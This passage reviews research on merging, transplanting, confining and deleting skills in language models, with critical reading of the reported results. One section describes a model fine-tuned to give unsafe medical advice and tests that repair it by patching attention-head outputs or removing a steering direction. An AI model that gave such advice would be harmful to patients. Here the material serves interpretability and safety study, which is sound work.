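| Medical model | 53.5% | 51.0% | 81.5% | 0.0% | 2.2% |
| Reasoning model | 30.2% | 38.0% | 86.7% | 56.7% | 29.8% |
| Plain merge of the task vectors | 39.3% | 31.0% | 63.5% | 0.0% | 2.8% |
| RCP-Merging | 54.1% | 55.5% | 84.3% | 33.3% | 18.4% |

The plain merge lost most of both skills, which can happen even if the two task vectors never change the same weight. Take two consecutive layers with matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$. Medical training adds $A_1$ and $A_2$ to them, and reasoning training adds $B_1$ and $B_2$. Ignoring nonlinear steps, the merged model computes

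$$(W_2 + A_2 + B_2)(W_1 + A_1 + B_1)\,x$$

This product contains the terms $A_2B_1x$ and $B_2A_1x$. In the first, a medical change in the second layer processes the output of a reasoning change in the first layer. Neither original model computed these terms, so training never ensured that they were harmless.

RCP-Merging avoided the collapse, but the AIME score still fell from 17 of 30 problems to 10, and the code score fell by more than a third. A language model acting as judge classed about 14% of the merged model's output across all the benchmarks as gibberish, though none on PubMedQA and only 6% on MedQA.

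The merged model also doesn't clearly reason better about medicine. If the reasoning skill had combined with the medical knowledge, the largest gain should have been on MedQA, whose exam questions describe a patient and require several steps. The merged model scored only 0.6 points above the medical model there. PubMedQA improved by 4.5 points, but its questions come with a research abstract to interpret. The experiment shows that one set of weights can keep much of both skills, but not whether the model uses them together.

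The table also gives reason to doubt the reasoning vector's gains. In these tests, the unmodified Qwen 2.5 7B, without chat training, scored 69.4% on GSM8K, while Zbeeb and colleagues report 55.3% for the chat version. Their set-up may have understated what the model could already do, leaving more room for an edit to improve the score.

*ReasonAny* (Yang, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a later method from the same first author, assumes that reasoning and medical knowledge depend on different sets of weights. It ranks weights by their gradient, which measures how much a small change in a weight would change the model's loss. It keeps changes to the weights with the smallest gradients for reasoning and to those with the largest for medicine, and drops any weight that appears in both sets.

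In one test, the researchers added a tenth of the reasoning task vector to the original 7B model. The model scored 83% on GSM8K when they chose the weights with the smallest gradients, but its performance collapsed when they chose those with the largest. By definition, a model is most sensitive to small changes in its high-gradient weights, so changing only those is likely to break it. The result therefore doesn't quite show that reasoning is stored in low-gradient weights.

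The merged medical model lost some of each skill. It scored 48.0% on MedQA, compared with 54.5% for the medical model alone, and 36.7% on AIME, compared with 60.0% for the reasoning model. These figures may be unreliable, because *ReasonAny* reports scores for its medical merge and its safety merge that match to two decimal places on three benchmarks, which is unlikely for two different models. It also reports a GSM8K score for the medical model that is 12 points lower than the one in *RCP-Merging*.

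### Repairing a model that gives bad medical advice

An exploratory experiment tested whether changing a few components could undo a harmful skill in a version of Qwen 2.5 7B fine-tuned to give bad medical advice. The experimenter ran both this model and the original on each question, and replaced the outputs of 17 of the fine-tuned model's 784 attention heads with the original's. The experimenter had chosen these heads through a search based on their effect on other medical questions.

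The experimenter also subtracted the two models' average hidden states to get a single direction for bad advice, then removed it from the bad model in one test and added it to the original model in another. A separate language model judged the answers and was not shown which condition they came from.

| Model and edit | Questions | Safe | Borderline | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 36 | 30 | 5 | 1 |
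| Bad model | 36 | 3 | 4 | 29 |
| Bad model, with outputs of 17 heads from the original | 36 | 27 | 8 | 1 |
| Bad model, direction removed | 36 | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| Original | 15 | 14 | 1 | 0 |
| Original, direction added | 15 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Original, random direction added | 15 | 12 | 2 | 1 |

Copying the heads' outputs made nearly all the unsafe answers safe. Adding the direction left 9 of 15 answers safe, compared with 12 for a random direction of the same size, a difference that chance could easily explain. A multiple-choice test would have suggested the opposite, because there the direction wiped out the original model's strong preference for safe options, while the random direction hardly changed it.

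The 17 heads had the same weights in both models because the fine-tuning had changed other parts of the network, so copying those weights would have changed nothing. The heads' outputs differed because their inputs differed. During the repair, the original model was still computing its own response to each question, and the heads passed on the relevant part of it. The result therefore doesn't mean that good medical advice is stored in those heads.

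The comparison between repairing and corrupting is also uneven. The repair used many components and new values for every question, while the attempt to corrupt the original used one fixed vector. The experimenter didn't try the matching test, which would have copied the bad model's head outputs into the original. A repeat on Llama 3.1 8B gave a weaker repair, raising safe answers from 3 out of 30 to 19, compared with 24 for the original Llama. Both tests used a single training run, so the results are tentative but worth following up.

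### Recipients of a different size

A task vector can't be added to a model of a different size, because their weights don't match. *Beyond Neural Incompatibility* (Gu, Aleti and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the donor's hidden states to train the recipient. Its method, SemAlign, finds the donor layers that matter for a task and pairs one with each recipient layer. It then converts the donor's hidden states into the recipient's space and uses them as training targets. SemAlign trains the recipient one layer at a time, from first to last. The final layer also learns by distillation, in which one model imitates another's output probabilities.

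An earlier version of the paper, *Beyond Neural Incompatibility* (2025), reports that Llama 2 models trained this way did better on four benchmarks than models that received the donor's weights more directly.

Each layer trains after the ones before it, so it can learn to use their new output. The later layers in the Pythia experiment could not adapt in this way. Once training ends, the recipient also works without the donor.

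However, SemAlign is closer to teaching than to transplanting. It needs training texts and computation for every recipient, and the training targets include whatever else the donor's states encode about those texts. If the texts were medical cases, the recipient could learn the medical topic along with the donor's facts, procedure and mistakes. Testing whether only the procedure had moved would require the same controls as any other transplant.

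### Confining a skill to chosen weights

All these methods start with a model that was not trained to keep skills separate. A developer who controls the training can instead decide in advance where in the model a skill should be stored. *Gradient Routing* (2024) does this by controlling the gradients used to update the weights during training. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) develops the idea into selective gradient masking, which is meant to make a body of knowledge removable.

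The difference between the two methods shows how knowledge can leak. Part of each layer multiplies its input $x$ by a matrix $W_{\text{up}}$ to get intermediate values $a$, and then multiplies those by $W_{\text{down}}$ to get its output $y$. Leaving out the nonlinear step between them, the gradients of the loss $L$ are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{\text{down}}} = g_y\,a^\top, \qquad g_a = W_{\text{down}}^\top\,g_y, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{\text{up}}} = g_a\,x^\top$$

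where $g_y$ and $g_a$ are the gradients with respect to $y$ and $a$. Suppose that some of the intermediate values are reserved for medicine. On medical texts, gradient routing sets $g_a$ to zero for all the others. This stops the corresponding rows of $W_{\text{up}}$ from changing, but $W_{\text{down}}$ can still learn from the medical text, because its gradient doesn't contain $g_a$. Earlier layers also receive a distorted signal, since theirs is computed from $g_a$.

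Selective gradient masking does not change $g_a$. On medical texts, it computes the gradients as usual, then discards the updates to every weight outside the reserved set. On all other texts, it sets the reserved weights to zero while the model makes its predictions, so the rest of the model learns to work without them. After training, the developer can delete the medical knowledge by permanently setting the reserved weights to zero.

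How well the reserved weights isolate medicine depends on the labels. A news story about a poisoning that wasn't labelled as medical would still teach the rest of the model some medicine. The reserved weights would also learn everything useful in the medical texts that the rest of the model didn't already provide, including their style and vocabulary. Labelling whole texts as medical would therefore separate medicine from other subjects but leave topic, knowledge and clinical procedure together in the same weights.

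A component that can be deleted can't necessarily be moved to another model. The reserved weights are trained to work with the hidden states that the rest of their model produces, so putting them into a model with a different training history would raise the same problem of mismatched coordinates as any other transplant between models. They would transfer best between models that share the same unreserved weights.

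In FlexOlmo, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI, several organisations each train an expert module on their own data, starting from the same public model. A developer can later combine the modules or leave some out. A hospital's module could be added without retraining the others, but leaving it out would not remove the medical knowledge already in the public model.

### Reserving a direction for a concept

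Training can also fix where a concept appears in the hidden states. Sparse Concept Anchoring adds two penalties to the usual loss. One pulls hidden states from labelled examples towards a chosen direction $e$, and the other pushes all hidden states away from it:

$$1 - \cos(h, e) \;\;\text{for labelled examples}, \qquad (e \cdot h)^2 \;\;\text{for all}$$

A state ends up near $e$ only if the first penalty outweighs the second. In a small test, a transformer with 64-dimensional hidden states learned to mix 216 colours, as in "red + blue = purple". The experimenters anchored red using labels on about 0.12% of the training lines. The labels marked whole lines and were often missing or wrong for nearby colours.

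With the first penalty alone, red moved to the chosen direction, but the other colours moved with it. Adding the second penalty separated them again. The effect also spread across tokens, so every state in a line that began with red moved towards the anchor, including the state for the plus sign. The experimenters reduced this by applying the pull mainly to whichever state in the line was already closest to the anchor. Colours without red then stayed about as far from the anchor as in ordinary models, and accuracy remained within 0.02 of theirs.

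Orange still has a moderate reading along the red direction, so the anchored concept is only partly exclusive. That is correct for colours, because orange contains red. Nobody has a similar chart of how much medical reasoning each text contains, so a correct partial reading would be harder to tell from a leak. The colour experiment also tested only where the concept ended up, and did not change or remove it to see how the answers changed.

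Steerling-8B applies built-in concepts at a much larger scale. According to Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, the developer's own report, the model has 8 billion parameters and trained on about 1.35 trillion tokens. An automatic system labelled passages of text with more than 33,000 concepts. After the last ordinary layer, a concept module represents the hidden state as a sum of known concepts, concepts the model discovered itself, and a remainder. In simplified form, with $c_i$ the strength of known concept $i$ and $e_i$ its direction, the score for word $y$ becomes

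$$W_y \cdot h = \sum_i c_i\,(W_y \cdot e_i) \;+\; W_y \cdot u \;+\; W_y \cdot r$$

where $W_y$ is the word's output vector, $u$ the part from discovered concepts and $r$ the remainder. Anyone can read off exactly how much each concept contributes to a word, and can strengthen or weaken a concept by changing $c_i$.

The module takes up 4% of the parameters. On average, Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of similar-sized open models that had used 2 to 16 times as much computation. The models also differ in training and design, so that gap doesn't isolate the module's effect on performance. For a better comparison, Guide Labs trained smaller models with and without the module and found a small loss of efficiency that did not grow with scale. It also reports that known and discovered concepts became easier to tell apart in larger models.

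Even if the sum is exact, a term may contain parts of other concepts. Two concepts can have similar directions $e_i$, and part of a concept can remain in $u$ or $r$, so setting $c_i$ to zero may not remove the concept completely.

The module's position also limits what transplanting its concepts could achieve. The module acts after the other layers have finished, so changing a medical concept there can make medical words more likely but can't change the reasoning that came before. The labels describe what a passage is about, so "differential diagnosis" would apply equally whether the passage reaches the right diagnosis or the wrong one.
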